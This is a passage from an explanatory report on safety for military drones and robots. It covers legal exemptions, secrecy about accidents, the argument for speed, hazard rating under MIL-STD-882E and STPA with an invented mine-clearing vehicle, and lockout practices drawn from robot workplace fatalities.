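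A soldier cannot simply resign. US law protects members of the armed forces who report dangers to an inspector general or to Congress, but such a report is out of proportion to a small safety request, such as asking a sergeant to wait until a battery has cooled down.

### Working where no laboratory could stand

Troops are increasingly arming and modifying drones themselves. In August 2026, Marines and soldiers of the US Army's 2nd Infantry Division fitted small drones with explosives on a firing range in South Korea. *US soldiers, Marines test explosive drones in South Korea* (Sampson, 2026) reports that this was the first time the division had used live ordnance with that drone. *US Army shows off its in-house 'Dragoons' drone with 3D-printed bombs* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany built, armed and flew its own drone, and claimed a first for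 doing so without contractors. A photograph shows a commercial model, the Orqa MRM2-10, with a 3D-printed device that holds the explosive, so the most dangerous part was apparently home-made.

The regiment treated the lack of outside help as an achievement, and militarily it was one, since a unit that can make its own drones does not have to wait for a supplier. But it also meant there were no contractors who might have noticed a mistake. Others could still do so, since an army base in Germany has ranges, medics and explosives specialists, and the regiment could ask for their help without holding up a battle.

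Ukraine's front-line workshops have far less choice. Soldiers and volunteers there repair damaged drones, change radios when Russian jamming makes old frequencies useless, and adapt commercial drones to carry munitions. The jamming can change within weeks, so sending drones back to a factory would often take too long. Many workshops are in basements, garages and houses within reach of Russian drones and artillery.

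Some of a laboratory's safety rules can increase the danger near the front. A laboratory keeps explosives in a separate, clearly marked building and limits who goes in. Near the front, a marked building may attract an attack, and every trip between buildings exposes someone to drones. A crew may reasonably decide to do everything in one cellar, although a single accident could then kill all of them. They can still limit the amount of explosive in the cellar and the number of people beside it, since neither precaution requires another building.

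Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, has told Congress that he learned a great deal from Ukraine's drones. At a hearing in April, he said, "Imagine what we could do if we weren't bound by the red tape!" (Hurwitz, 2026). Ukraine's experience is a good argument for letting soldiers change a radio in an afternoon, but a weaker one for dropping safety checks in Germany, because Ukrainian units work without a laboratory's protection out of necessity.

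Small units also lack people who know what can go wrong. Someone skilled at flying and repairing drones may know little about explosives, and an infantry colonel who must approve a new drone may know little about its software or battery. The Daily Beast reported that, after a drone explosion injured a soldier, an Army explosives-safety specialist warned that haste was causing people to ignore basic principles.

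Experts cannot make up for what these operators lack by inspecting each machine. According to The Daily Beast, the Pentagon plans to help produce roughly 340,000 drones over two years, or about 465 a day. If a specialist could examine ten a day, inspecting them all would take about 47 specialists working seven days a week, not counting repeat inspections of drones that soldiers modify. Experts can do more good by working on the design and training the people who handle the drones. The loss of a common minimum training standard is therefore more serious for these drones than for a weapon that only specialists handle.

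### What the law exempts

Military machines are exempt from many safety laws, but the exemptions are narrower than people often assume. In the United States, federal agencies must protect their employees from workplace dangers except where the work involves "uniquely military equipment, systems, and operations". OSHA's *Definitions* (29 CFR 1960.2), a federal workplace-safety regulation, applies this phrase to the design of equipment unique to national defence, such as missiles and tanks. The phrase also covers uniquely military operations, such as field manoeuvres and military flights, and the associated research, testing and development. The safety rules still apply to work that resembles private industry, including the repair and modification of aircraft and vehicles, except for equipment trials.

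A civilian technician who changes a drone's propeller in an army workshop therefore keeps the ordinary protection. If the same technician helps test-fly an armed drone the next morning, the exemption probably applies. Cheap drones make it harder to tell where the exemption applies, because a commercial quadcopter with a munition attached is only partly unique to national defence. A neighbouring provision of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) makes clear that the exemption does not release government contractors from their own duties, so Shield AI's employees remain under ordinary workplace law.

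The regulation's definition of an employee excludes members of the armed forces, who depend on the military's own policy for similar protection. For example, according to the Naval Safety Command's *Military unique designation* (2025), all Navy personnel, civilian and military, must follow the workplace-safety rules, and only the command's head can declare an operation uniquely military. A unit that wants this status must explain why it cannot comply, how it manages the risk and how it keeps its people informed. As of August 2025, the Navy had approved only four such operations, all in shipyards. The regulation simply lists naval operations as exempt, so the Navy requires more of its units than the regulation does.

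The exemption appears unchanged. OSHA lists no amendment to these definitions after August 2013, and the Navy still quoted the wording in 2025.

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will require manufacturers of machinery to assess its risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to remove or minimise them by design. It sets special assessment procedures for systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function and can change their own behaviour. The regulation does not cover weapons, machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes", or research machinery specially built for temporary use in laboratories. Until January 2027, an older directive applies, and its *Article 1 Scope* excludes military, police and research machines in nearly the same words.

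The regulation exempts a walking robot that a company has "specially designed" for soldiers. If an army buys an ordinary commercial one, the manufacturer still has to meet the regulation. The regulation also excludes means of transport by air, so it matters more for robot arms and walking robots than for drones.

The research exclusion covers only machines specially built for research and for temporary use in a laboratory, so a start-up's prototype that delivers parcels around a business park is unlikely to qualify. Anyone who builds machinery and puts it into service for their own use also counts as a manufacturer, even if they never sell it. Taken literally, this includes a hobbyist with a home-made walking robot, although inspectors are unlikely to learn of such a machine.

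The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as a ministry, a company or anyone else supplies or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows this exclusion in Article 2(3) after the amendments of July 2026. According to DATUREX's copy of the law's explanatory text, the exclusion also covers a civilian system when an army puts it to military use, even without modifying it. The army's commercial walking robot could therefore remain under the machinery rules while its software falls outside the AI Act.

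The same amendments will simplify this for machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by a French organisation that tracks workplace-safety rules, explains that the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will move into the machinery regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. Machines built specially for soldiers will be exempt from that regulation too.

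The official reason for the military exclusion, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, is that defence belongs largely to the member states and that public international law is the more appropriate framework. Relying on international law is reasonable for deciding whom a weapon may attack, but it does little for a technician whose hand is next to the propeller, because the laws of war mostly concern what armies do to enemies and civilians. The technician has to depend on national law and the army's own rules, which vary by country.

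### Secrecy

Secrecy can stop a small team from learning about earlier accidents, which could help it avoid similar ones. The manufacturer of the gun at Lohatla had not passed on news of an earlier failure. Armies also withhold their own findings, and American policy may encourage this. The Department of War memorandum lets the new drone manager classify information about technologies and operations. The manager can also arrange for special access programmes, which restrict information to a short list of approved people.

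Some military secrecy is necessary, because an enemy who knows which radio signal confuses a drone can use it. But much of the information that prevents accidents is useless to an enemy, such as the fact that a propeller injured two people or that a certain battery catches fire on the charger. An army could publish the injury and its immediate cause while keeping the range, frequencies and targets secret.

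Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about accidents. Shield AI writes and reviews its own mishap report after each crash, so customers depend on its honesty. This dependence would be a weakness even if Miller's allegations proved false. The European Union's machinery regulation handles the same problem fairly well. Authorities must protect trade secrets but can still circulate warnings. Every five years, member states must also supply data on accidents and serious near misses involving the most dangerous categories of machine. The regulation does not cover machines built for armies, so their accidents need not appear in the data.

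### The case for speed

Delay can also lead to deaths. UAS Vision's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a repost of a trade-press article, argued that Hegseth's changes "could not come soon enough", because the Pentagon had moved extremely slowly while soldiers elsewhere died learning what drones can do. Hegseth pointed out that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine.

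This argument can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a unit at war loses two soldiers a month because it has no drone to scout ahead. Six soldiers would die during a three-month test programme. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the drone has a fault that would kill ten soldiers before anyone corrected it, the tests would save one life on average, so the unit should skip them and fly. In peacetime the delay would cause few deaths or none, and the same tests would be worth doing. An army preparing for war is somewhere in between, and honest people will disagree about how soon the war might come.

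The calculation justifies skipping only precautions that take a long time, and many take very little. Keeping people away from a propeller takes seconds, and leaving a child out of a test flight takes no time. Hegseth's memorandum is most persuasive where it attacks months of paperwork, but it seems that preventing either of Shield AI's hand injuries would not have required such a delay.

Defenders of speed also argue, often rightly, that cheap prototypes are supposed to crash. A team that never breaks anything may be testing too gently, and crashes in an empty field can teach it more than meetings can. But this argument fits the V-BAT poorly, because each one costs about $1 million and Shield AI was already selling it to several countries. Its faults could also spread to the X-BAT, a much larger drone that Shield AI is developing to fly beside fighter jets and that is expected to cost about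 $30 million. According to a company presentation, the X-BAT will use the same flight controls.

When Reuters asked whether that worried the Pentagon, a spokesperson called risk a critical learning process and cited the department's mandate to "embrace risk, break things, and deliver capabilities at speed and scale". But people learn from a crash only if somebody records honestly what happened. If Miller is right that Shield AI altered its mishap reports, its customers took the risk without being able to learn from those reports.

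A fair test of the argument for speed is who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it.

| Event | Who bore the risk | Whether they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A prototype crashes in an empty field | The company that owns it | Yes |
| A V-BAT crash starts a grass fire | Neighbours and fire crews | The neighbours had no say |
| A V-BAT fails to detect a Cessna | Two employees and a child | The employees presumably did, but the child was too young to |
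| A propeller injures a Romanian official during training | A customer's trainee | To the training, but it is unclear whether she knew of the earlier injury |
| Soldiers in Germany arm a drone they built | The soldiers and anyone nearby | They joined the army voluntarily, but were probably following orders |
| A Ukrainian crew modifies a drone near the front | The crew | Some are conscripts, but they may need the drone to survive |

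The argument is strongest for the Ukrainian crew, because the people who might die from a badly made drone are also the ones who might die without it. It is much weaker for the neighbours in Texas, who suffered a fire without any benefit they could recognise. American soldiers are a harder case. They volunteered for dangerous work, and armies have always had training accidents, but agreeing to face an enemy is different from agreeing to handle an unchecked drone, especially if the soldier doesn't know it is unchecked.

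Hegseth's memorandum justifies rapid modifications partly on the ground that front-line troops bear the greatest risk, which implies that they should have more say over their equipment. That is a good principle, but the memorandum gives the authority to a colonel, who will rarely be the one handling the drone. A unit can come closer to the principle at almost no cost if, before a test, it tells everyone who will stand near the machine how it has failed in the past and lets any of them refuse to take part.

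## Listing the hazards and rating the risk

Listing hazards takes fewer resources than any other part of safety work, because it needs only a table, a few hours and some people who know the machine. The team then rates each hazard by how badly it could hurt somebody and how likely that is, and deals with the worst ones first. A small team can use the same methods as a large defence programme, but people usually trust some of the numbers more than they should.

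The example from here on is an invented team of eight people who build and run a driverless mine-clearing vehicle. The vehicle weighs five tonnes and moves on tracks at a slow walking pace. Its flail, a spinning shaft at the front with heavy chains, beats the ground to set off mines or break them up. Software steers the vehicle along a planned lane and controls the flail, while an operator watches from a distance and can send a stop command by radio. Wire and roots collect in the chains, so about six times a day the vehicle backs out onto cleared ground and a technician walks up and pulls out the debris. At 200 working days a year, that makes 6,000 entries within reach of the flail over five years. These numbers and the failure rates below are invented, and nobody should use them for a real machine.

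### Starting from somebody else's list

A team listing hazards does better to start from the 36 short rules, called precepts, in the Department of Defense's 2021 guide for unmanned systems than from a blank page, because a team with a blank page tends to list whatever it already worries about. Nine of the rules are for managers, 12 for the people who operate the machine and 15 for its designers. For example, managers should have off-the-shelf parts and software upgrades assessed for safety. Operators should load and energise weapons as late as possible. Designers should prevent the unintended release of weapons "or any other form of hazardous energy", which covers a flail.

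The precepts are advisory, but a programme that departs from one should record its engineering reason and have the person who accepts the risk review that reason. The team of eight could do something similar in an afternoon by writing "yes", "no" or "does not apply" beside each precept, with a sentence of explanation.

The guide replaced the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), which had 30 precepts. The older guide's working group compared them with more than 115 policy documents and found 12 precepts that neither the department's policy nor the individual services' policies covered. One was the rule that a crew should treat a machine as unsafe until somebody has verified that it is safe.

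Advances in autonomy soon left gaps in the 2007 guide. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Demmick and Fornoff, 2018), presented at a robotics conference, listed six subjects that still had no meaningful safety guidance, including artificial intelligence and ways to verify autonomous functions. It also included draft precepts, some stricter than the final ones. In the draft, the operator "must have the ability" to end the machine's mission, while in the 2021 guide the operator "should" have it, "if appropriate and feasible". The softer wording allows for machines that nobody can reach by radio. The mine-clearing vehicle has a radio, so its team should follow the draft.

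The 2021 guide also gives five example mishaps that a programme can use to find its most important hazards, but only two of the examples apply to the vehicle.

| Example mishap | Mine-clearing vehicle | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended or abnormal operation, or degraded performance | The flail starts beside a technician, or turns too slowly and leaves a live mine in ground that people believe is clear | Yes |
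| Inadvertent firing or release of weapons | It carries no weapons | No |
| Firing on unintended targets | It has no targets | No |
| Damage to itself from its own weapon | Mines may damage it, but they belong to somebody else | No |
| Vehicle collision | It runs into a person or the operator's truck | Yes |

The 2007 guide names minefield clearing as a use for unmanned machines, and its list of nine mishaps suits the vehicle better. It includes "personnel injury", which the later list lacks. This heading is useful because it leads people to think of injuries that involve no malfunction. For example, a working flail can throw a stone at an onlooker, and a vehicle can crush somebody while being loaded onto a trailer. Omitting the heading is still defensible, since any of the other mishaps can cause an injury.

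Degraded performance deserves more attention than its place at the end of a long heading suggests, because a missed mine might kill a farmer a year later, when the team has moved on and may never hear of it. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide also includes, in a separate list of safety concerns, a machine that returns to base in an unsafe condition, which for this team could mean a live mine tangled in the chains.

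After these lists, the team should work through the vehicle's life in order, from unloading and fuelling to flailing, clearing debris, changing chains, updating software, storage and scrapping. At each stage it should ask what holds energy, who is nearby and what those people expect the vehicle to do. The technician who pulls out the wire should help answer these questions, because a programmer may not know that the job requires both hands and puts the technician's head close to the shaft.

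### Severity, probability and the matrix

The Department of Defense's military standard *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, defines hazard and mishap and also contains the usual American method of rating hazards. It is still in force with one set of changes. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1, of 27 September 2023, as the latest version, and a U.S. Air Force supplement from May 2026 still cites the standard.

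A larger revision may follow. DeLuca and Vega, two officials in the Pentagon's engineering office, reported in October 2024 that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The options then were to revise the standard, replace parts of it, or cancel it and adopt one from outside the government.

Under the standard, a team puts each hazard into one of four severity classes. A catastrophic mishap could cause death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cause a loss of at least $1 million. A marginal one could make somebody miss a day of work or cause a loss of at least $100,000, and anything less is negligible. A technician's lost hand and a wrecked million-dollar drone are both critical, so a team should record whether it means an injury or a financial loss.

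The team also chooses one of five probability levels, and the matrix gives the risk for each combination. The numbers in the first column come from an appendix to the standard that serves only as guidance.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (0.1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (0.01 to 0.1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
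| Occasional (0.001 to 0.01) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.000001 to 0.001) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 0.000001) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to this level, so a hazard that could kill somebody never rates below medium until the team has removed it.

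The matrix is good for deciding what to work on first, but it is crude. The "remote" level covers a thousandfold range of probability, so one hazard can be hundreds of times more likely than another in the same cell. Organisations may adapt the matrix if they get formal approval. Under the U.S. Air Force supplement, the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, which tests aircraft and engines, combines medium and low risks into a single low class. Its staff review these risks every three years and whenever somebody modifies the system.

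### A flail that starts at the wrong moment

The most obvious hazard for the technician is that the flail starts while he is clearing debris. Suppose that on each entry there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a computer fault starts it while he is within reach. Over the vehicle's life:

expected events = entries × chance of a fault = 6,000 × 0.0001 = 0.6

The chance of at least one such event is about 45 per cent. The hazard is therefore frequent, and since a flail could easily kill the technician, the risk is high.

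In the Department of Defense standard, possible remedies come in order of preference:

1. **Eliminate the hazard.** The team could fit a rake that strips the chains, so that nobody has to approach them.
2. **Change the design to reduce the risk.** It could choose chains that collect less wire, which would mean fewer entries.
3. **Add a safety device.** It could fit a lock that cuts the flail's power.
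4. **Add a warning.** A horn could sound for ten seconds before the flail starts.
5. **Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.** The technician could follow a checklist and wear a helmet.

Remedies near the top work even when people are tired or in a hurry. For hazards that could kill or permanently disable somebody, a programme should avoid relying on the last group alone. That group includes the warning stickers near the V-BAT's propeller.

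Suppose the rake doesn't work well enough and the team chooses the lock. The technician turns a switch that disconnects the flail's power without involving the computer, padlocks it and keeps the key in his pocket. If the lock fails to hold the power off 1 time in 1,000, and its failures have nothing to do with the computer's, the two chances multiply:

expected events = 6,000 × 0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0006

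The lock has made the accident a thousand times less likely, but it still falls in the matrix's serious category. A thousand vehicles with locks would together have 0.6 expected events, the same as one vehicle without a lock, although the rating seems harsh for a single vehicle.

The rating also depends on what the team counts. If it rates the hazard per entry instead of over the vehicle's life, the vehicle without a lock has a probability of 0.0001. That is "remote", so the risk improves to serious, the same as for the locked vehicle over its life, even though the machine has not changed. If the team builds a second locked vehicle and counts both, the expected number is 0.0012, and the risk is high again. The standard allows several bases, including flight hours, missile firings and the life of one item, but a programme must document the numerical definitions it uses. A small team should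 choose its basis before it calculates, and the working life of every machine it expects to run is a sensible choice.

### One mistake that defeats both protections

The calculation above is right only if the computer and the lock fail independently, and they may not. If the team lets the computer operate the lock to save money, a fault that starts the flail could also release the lock. Even a separate lock works only if somebody uses it. A technician in a hurry might skip the whole checklist, without putting the computer into maintenance mode or turning the switch.

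Let *c* be the share of dangerous faults in which the same mistake also defeats the lock. The lock is useless in those cases, and in the rest it fails 1 time in 1,000:

expected events = 0.6 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.001]

| Faults in which one mistake defeats both protections | Expected events | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 | Serious |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0066 | High |
| 1 in 10 | 0.061 | High |
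| All | 0.6 | High |

If one mistake always defeats both protections, the whole gain is lost. Even if the shared mistake occurs in only 1 in 100 faults, the expected number is 11 times higher than the team thought. The rating stays at serious only if the shared mistake occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,500 faults. A better lock would hardly help here, because the shared mistake causes most of the risk. The team would do more good by asking what the two protections have in common, such as a battery, a cable, a programmer or a habit.

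The Department of Defense's 2021 guide includes a design precept to minimise failures with a common cause. The department's 2007 guide has a more concrete rule for firing weapons, which calls for at least two independent messages in the right order, each from a separate action by whoever is in control. At least one message should come from outside the machine. The team can apply this idea to the flail by requiring both the technician's key and a command from the operator before it starts. Two people can still make the same mistake, for instance if each assumes the other has looked.

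### Software that has authority

The 1 in 10,000 is the least reliable number in the example. Engineers can estimate how fast a metal part wears out by measuring similar parts, but a software flaw appears whenever its conditions occur. If it appears on every cold morning, a number based on warm afternoons would be worthless.

The Department of Defense standard therefore leaves probability out of the first assessment of software. The team considers how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has. Together these give an index that sets how thoroughly to check the software. For a mishap that could kill, it works like this:

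| Control category | What the software does | Index | What the team analyses before safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but leaves time for a person or an independent safeguard to act | 1 | The same |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues a command that something else must complete, with independent backups | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
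| Influential | Gives a person information for a decision | 3 | Requirements and architecture |
| No safety impact | Has nothing to do with the hazard | 5 | Nothing further |

If the vehicle's software can start the flail by itself and nothing can intervene, the software is in the first category. Adding one independent lock would probably move it to the second. That makes the technician much safer, but it doesn't reduce the checking required, because he could still die. The team can skip the code analysis only if somebody else has to complete the start command and there are independent backups. Skipping it could save a team with two programmers months of work, and the extra switches may cost much less than that work.

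A learned function is even harder to check. If the vehicle uses a neural network to recognise people, reading the code reveals little, because the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. The Department of Defense expects existing techniques to become insufficient for autonomous functions as software grows in size and complexity. Its older standard treats insufficient evidence as a risk, so if a supplier won't explain how it tested its person-detector, the team should rate the hazard as though the detector sometimes fails.

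### Commands that are unsafe although nothing is broken

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents in complex systems happen even though every part works as designed. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and computers give commands, get information back and sometimes give the wrong command because their model of the situation is wrong.

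Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. The team first decides which losses and hazards it wants to prevent. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the machine, showing the commands sent and the information that comes back. Next, it asks whether each command could be dangerous if it is not given, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon. Finally, it works out how each dangerous case could happen.

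The "stop" command is a good one to try, because most people assume that stopping is always safe.

| Problem with the stop command | How somebody could get hurt |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Dust hides a technician who is walking up to the vehicle, so the operator sees no reason to stop |
| Somebody gives it at a bad place | The vehicle stops on uncleared ground, and a person has to walk among mines to recover it |
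| It acts in the wrong order | The flail stops before the tracks do, and the vehicle rolls onto ground it has not beaten |
| It ends too soon | The radio drops out and reconnects, the software resumes its task, and the flail starts beside the technician |

The last row describes the same accident as the earlier calculation, but without a fault. The programmer may have had a good reason to let the vehicle resume, since a brief loss of radio contact would otherwise leave it stranded among mines. He was thinking of the vehicle at work in a lane and forgot about the technician.

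This oversight could matter more than the fault. If the radio drops out and reconnects on 1 entry in 100, the software will try to restart the flail 60 times over the vehicle's life. If the lock fails 1 time in 1,000, the expected number of events is 0.06, a hundred times the earlier figure, which makes the risk high. A cheap remedy is available, since the stop should simply stay in force until the technician has left and somebody deliberately resets it. The vehicle's stopping distance and the time the flail takes to stop spinning are separate matters that depend on speed, weight and brakes.

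An older method, the fault tree, starts with the accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. The tree for the flail would have "flail hits technician" at the top and, below it, two events that must happen together, a false start and a failed lock. A fault tree shows combinations well, and it can produce a probability when the failure rates are known. It can include the reconnecting radio, but only if somebody thinks of it. STPA makes that more likely, because the analyst has to ask what happens when a stop ends too soon. But STPA gives no probability, so the team still has to decide where the hazard belongs in the matrix.

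Leveson and her colleague John Thomas claim in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in comparisons STPA found everything the traditional methods did, and more. They are not neutral judges, but Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner of the University of Stuttgart reported a more independent test in 2015. They had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis, which examines the ways each part can fail, to three systems, including a train door controller. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took these inexperienced analysts longer. The three methods did not differ significantly in how easy the students found them to understand or use.

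This result supports STPA only modestly. Students working on textbook-sized problems may not resemble engineers who know their machine, and a longer list of requirements may not prevent more accidents. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis on a car's collision-avoidance system and found that the two methods gave similar results, which is less favourable to STPA.

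It seems reasonable for eight people to use STPA on the few commands that could kill someone, such as start, stop, resume and reverse. They can keep the multiplication for parts with measured failure rates, such as the lock.

### How a poor analysis shows

An outsider can often recognise a poor hazard analysis without knowing much about the machine. One sign is guessed probabilities, such as the same unsourced round number in every row, or a risk that dropped from high to serious between two meetings although nobody changed the machine. When there are no data, the Department of Defense standard lets a team use verbal descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible", which is more honest than making up a decimal. If a team does guess a number, it should also recalculate the risk with a number ten times worse. If the lock failed 1 time in 100, for example, there would be 0.006 expected events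 and the flail would be a high risk again.

A hazard list is also probably incomplete if every hazard on it occurs while the machine is doing its main job. People get closest to machines when they clean, repair, load or inspect them. Kenji Urada was inspecting a fault when he died, and the gun at Lohatla had just come back from a repair. A list for the mine-clearing vehicle that covers flailing in detail but leaves out debris and chain changes misses the times when the technician is in the most danger.

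The standard requires a record of each hazard, the mishap it could cause, the risk before and after the remedy, the evidence that the remedy works, and who accepted the remaining risk. A small team can keep this in a spreadsheet, with two more columns for the name of the person who must fix the hazard and a date. If a row says "team to monitor" instead of naming someone, the hazard has no owner and will probably still be there next year. The person who must fix the hazard need not be the one who accepts the remaining risk, and in a team of eight it is better if they are different people.

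The row for the reconnecting radio might list the hazard as "flail restarts during debris clearing" and the risk as high, even with the lock. The remedy would be a stop that lasts until somebody resets it, and the owner would be one of the two programmers, listed by name. To test the change, the technician could disconnect the flail's drive, and the programmer could then interrupt and restore the radio link 50 times to see whether the software ever sends a start command. The row stays open until they have run this test, which they repeat after every software update that affects the radio or the flail.

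## Keeping people away from dangerous energy, and stopping the machine

Workers killed by robots were usually within reach of the machine while it moved under its own power, often because they were there to fix it. A locked switch or a solid fence protects workers whether the movement comes from a broken part, a software flaw or a colleague's mistake. An emergency stop is for when those protections fail. It takes time to work, and stopping a walking robot or an aircraft this way can itself injure people.

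### What people were doing when they died

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted the 41 American deaths that Schneier and Ottenheimer mention. Layne, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. In 32 of the deaths, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power.

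At least 24 of the deaths, or 59 per cent, occurred during maintenance. The descriptions name the task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those it was unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or trouble-shooting. Such jobs are usually short, which makes it tempting to leave the power on. The true share of maintenance deaths may be higher, because the older descriptions contain less detail. Maintenance accounted for 8 of 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 16 of 22 in the second.

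NIOSH had earlier counted more deaths over a shorter period, 61 from 1992 to 2015 according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. Definitions may explain part of the difference, because Layne excluded cases where the description mentioned a robot that had nothing to do with the death. He still thinks his count is too low, since his search would have missed a report that said only "manipulator". All 41 deaths he counted were in private industry, so they are weak evidence about military machines.

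Injuries are far more common than deaths. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders and colleagues found 77 severe robot accidents in reports that American employers filed between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them and mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 and mostly broke legs and feet. A sensor designed to detect a whole person could miss a hand or foot in danger.

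*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 injury claims. One was for a death, and 85 per cent were for minor injuries. The number of claims fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years. Robots probably became more common in Ohio during that time, so the risk per robot may have fallen further. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards helped, which is plausible, but better robots or a change in the kind of work could also have reduced claims.

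In the Ohio claims where the description made clear whether the robot had a cage, 336 involved a robot without one and 150 a robot with one. People therefore get hurt at caged robots too, but these numbers don't show how well cages work, because nobody knows how many of the state's robots had them.

### Removing the energy, or enclosing it

The strongest protection is to use less energy. A team can choose a lighter arm, a slower motor or a soft gripper, or automate the task that brings people close. The Grainger College of Engineering recommends soft grippers for this reason. This protection fails if somebody later fits a bigger motor or raises the speed limit to get more work done. It also isn't available when the machine needs dangerous energy to do its job, as a mine-clearing flail does.

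If the energy has to stay, the next choice is a fixed enclosure. A guard fails if it has gaps, if people can climb over it, or if someone removes it for a repair and leaves it off. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a die-casting firm with about 280 employees that bought a used robot and put two horizontal rails around it, with an interlocked gate. The firm also installed a steel post to limit the arm's swing if the robot went out of control. The enclosure still had openings of 32 inches (81 centimetres) beside the gate and 19 inches (48 centimetres) at the far end of the rail.

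On a Saturday in July 1984, an operator with 15 years' experience went through one of these gaps or over the rail. His colleagues thought he wanted to clear scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The back of the robot swung round and pinned him against the post, and he died five days later.

Sanderson and colleagues thought the man's own behaviour might have been the main cause, because a training course he had completed three weeks earlier warned against going in. That seems too generous to the firm. Other workers had seen him inside before while the robot was running, so it was already clear that the rails did not keep people out. The post was a safety device, but nobody had noticed that it created a place where the robot could crush someone. After the accident the firm put up a fence that closed the gaps.

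Layne found that at least 29 of the 41 deaths were at employers with more than 100 workers. Few small firms could afford robots until recently, so this doesn't mean they were safer. Sanderson and colleagues predicted that smaller companies would buy used robots, fit them into existing workshops and put little effort into written safety rules.

### Interlocks and lockout

People sometimes have to enter an enclosure, usually through an interlocked gate. Workers can defeat the interlock with tape or a spare key, and they often have a reason to, such as needing to watch the robot move to find a fault. It is better to provide a slow mode for that job, in which the robot moves only while the person inside holds down a switch. An interlock also fails to protect someone inside if a colleague closes the gate and restarts the robot. The restart button should therefore be outside the fence, where the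 person pressing it can see the whole enclosure.

Lockout protects the person inside more reliably. It usually goes like this:

1. The technician tells everyone nearby that the machine is going out of service.
2. They shut it down and disconnect every energy supply, including air and hydraulic pressure.
3. Each person who will work within reach fits their own padlock to the switch and keeps the key.
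4. They release or block any energy that remains, for example by lowering a raised arm or waiting for a flail to stop spinning.
5. They try to start the machine, to prove that it can't start.

A US regulation, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires a procedure of this kind for servicing most industrial machines. The procedure is one of the few laboratory-grade protections that a small workshop can copy in full, since it needs only a switch that takes a padlock, a few padlocks and the time to use them.

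Personal padlocks prevent accidents like one of the four Japanese deaths that Sanderson and colleagues summarise, in which a worker started a welding robot while another man was still within its reach. The final test, an attempt to start the machine, catches equipment left on by mistake. Ivanova (2023), in *A Tesla factory robot reportedly attacked a worker and left them bleeding*, relays an account by The Information, a technology news site, of an accident at Tesla's factory in Austin in 2021. Two unnamed witnesses said that an engineer was working on three robots without realising one was still on, and that it pinned the engineer against a surface until a colleague pressed an emergency stop. Tesla did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The robot was probably just continuing its cycle, so "attacked" is a poor word for what it did. An attempt to start all three robots would have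 revealed which one still had power.

People most often skip lockout because the job is short. A technician who clears wire from the flail six times a day might spend longer fitting the padlock than removing the wire. The team can make lockout quicker by putting the switch next to where the technician works, which would help much more than telling the technician to be more careful.

A remote control can also start a machine by accident. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes a man who operated a demolition robot with a controller worn at his waist. He approached without first putting the robot into emergency stop. When he moved its power cable, the controller bumped against the robot, which moved and pinned him against a wall.

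### Detecting people, and warning them

Light curtains, pressure mats and laser scanners can stop a machine when somebody comes close. They suit mobile robots because a fence can't move with the robot. The Grainger College of Engineering requires these devices to fail safely, so a broken light curtain should stop the robot just as it would if a person crossed it. But a working device can still miss somebody in dust, in poor light or outside its field of view.

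In 2015 a driverless forklift at a water-bottling company in Washington State detected an obstacle, stopped and sounded its alarm. A 45-year-old worker responded. Schoonover and colleagues report that he probably bent or knelt under the raised forks, where the sensors could not detect him, to pull out a piece of plastic. With the plastic gone, the forklift resumed work by itself, and the forks came down and crushed him.

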